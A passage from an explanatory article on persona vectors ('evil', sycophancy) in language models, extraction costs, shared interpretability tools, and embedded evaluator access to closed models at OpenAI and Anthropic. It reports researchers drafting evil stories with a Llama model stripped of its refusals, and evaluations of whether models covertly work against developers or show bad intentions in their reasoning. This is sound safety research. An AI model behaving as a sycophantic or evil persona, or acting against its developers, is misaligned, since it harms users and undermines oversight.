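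Early vectors persisted less consistently through later training in Apertus than in the other model. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked on the finished assistant, but "evil" vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

It is also unclear whether the surviving vectors represent one fixed character. The researchers built three "evil" vectors from the fully pretrained OLMo, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. Every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector steered the model on all three kinds of text.

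| Source of the "evil" vector | Generated pairs that passed the filter | Average rise in evil score when steered | Average coherence when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 72% | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogues | 14% | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Stories | 28% | 12.2 | 71.6 |

The scores run from 0 to 100, so the average effects are modest, and they varied widely between answers. The ranking of the three sources also changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model as judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. The dialogue vector then had the largest average effect instead of the smallest. The vectors hardly changed, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 for each of the four traits.

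The kind of evil in the generated text also changed during pretraining. Sadism, or harm done for pleasure, became more common in both models. A form of sycophancy in which the speaker avoids addressing a problematic view became rarer in OLMo, but not in Apertus. An early "evil" vector and a late one can therefore come from texts about somewhat different behaviour.

The study also depended on other models. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the prompts, which required only ordinary paid access. Leading models routinely refused to help with the evil stories, so the researchers drafted examples with a public version of Llama 3 8B modified to remove its refusals, then edited them by hand.

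Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that developers should try to shape personas during pretraining, for instance by filtering the data, but their experiments don't test this. Researchers can use released checkpoints to see when a direction appears, but to test what caused it they would have to retrain a model on different data, which takes far more compute than steering an existing one.

To answer some questions about later training, researchers need the training data as well. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, published its post-training data and code along with the weights. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test targeted fixes. Outsiders cannot do this when a developer releases only the final weights.

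### Costs and shared tools

Extracting one persona vector takes little compute, since a few hundred answers can be enough, but testing it thoroughly takes more. The full sweep by Zeng and colleagues takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait and about 530 GPU-hours per model, or 22 days on one GPU. Using gpt-oss-20b as the judge avoided paying a company to score every answer.

Many university groups can do that, but a researcher with only a laptop would have to test fewer traits or use a smaller model. Larger models need more memory and take longer per answer, which may be one reason so many of these studies use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

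Shared tools can save more work than efficient extraction does. Lu and colleagues generated 330,000 role-played answers per model to build the role-vector library for the Assistant Axis. Kelkar and colleagues could download that library and immediately test it on sycophancy.

The released autoencoders made Vetter and colleagues' study possible in the same way. Neuronpedia users need even less, because they can look up a feature in a browser and see the text that activates it. People without a GPU can therefore judge whether a label such as "Machiavellian strategist" seems fair, although they can't test the feature's effect by reading.

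Existing vectors and autoencoders also influence which models people study. Each works only with the model it was made for, so researchers who want to reuse one have to use that model too. Kelkar and colleagues tested two of the three models in the role-vector library, and Vetter and colleagues used models with public autoencoders. Findings on these models are easier to compare, but the models are now far behind the most capable ones, and behaviors particular to Qwen or Gemma could be mistaken for general facts about language models.

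### What negotiated access allows

A company can also let selected outsiders study a closed model under an agreement. Such evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) API access to GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's unedited written reasoning for tests in June.

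Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR similar access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with non-public information about how the companies used AI. The written reasoning helps evaluators look for bad intentions, but nobody can compute a persona vector from text alone.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

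It isn't certain that METR's access includes activations. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* names customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers and model architecture as exclusions. It doesn't name activations, so METR may be able to read them if the risk teams can. The architecture exclusion could still restrict this, because the number of entries in a persona vector reveals the model's width, and its layer number reveals something about the model's depth. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it, but can require METR to redact some of them from published work.

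OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to the passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A researcher who can run a checkpoint with their own code can record its activations, while one who can only send it prompts gets text. The terms of METR's access, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe it as "sampling relevant checkpoints" from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. If that means only prompting the checkpoints, METR could score how sycophantic each one's answers are, but could not tell whether a sycophancy direction in the activations had grown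 stronger.

Apollo will have access to selected models and training checkpoints, plus tools for independent testing, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. This might involve activations, but the quoted terms don't specify that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, mainly the tests and their results.

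Goodfire's agreement comes closest to the access that persona research needs. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that Goodfire's interpretability researchers will "analyze model internals". *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that their access includes internal signals during training, so they can almost certainly read activations. It is less clear whether they can also steer the models, since monitoring and debugging a training run can both start from recorded activations alone. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of this assessment the vaguest of the four.

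Critics think the OpenAI agreements fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, called their scopes very narrow in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

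For persona research, internal messages matter less than permission to run one's own code on a model and publish the results. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings as the work progresses. Its position as an outsider is also complicated, because Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying it. Goodfire remained independent and wants to sell its technology to several developers. If it publishes a persona direction from an unreleased OpenAI model, other researchers won't be able to rerun the experiment, just as they can't with feature #10.
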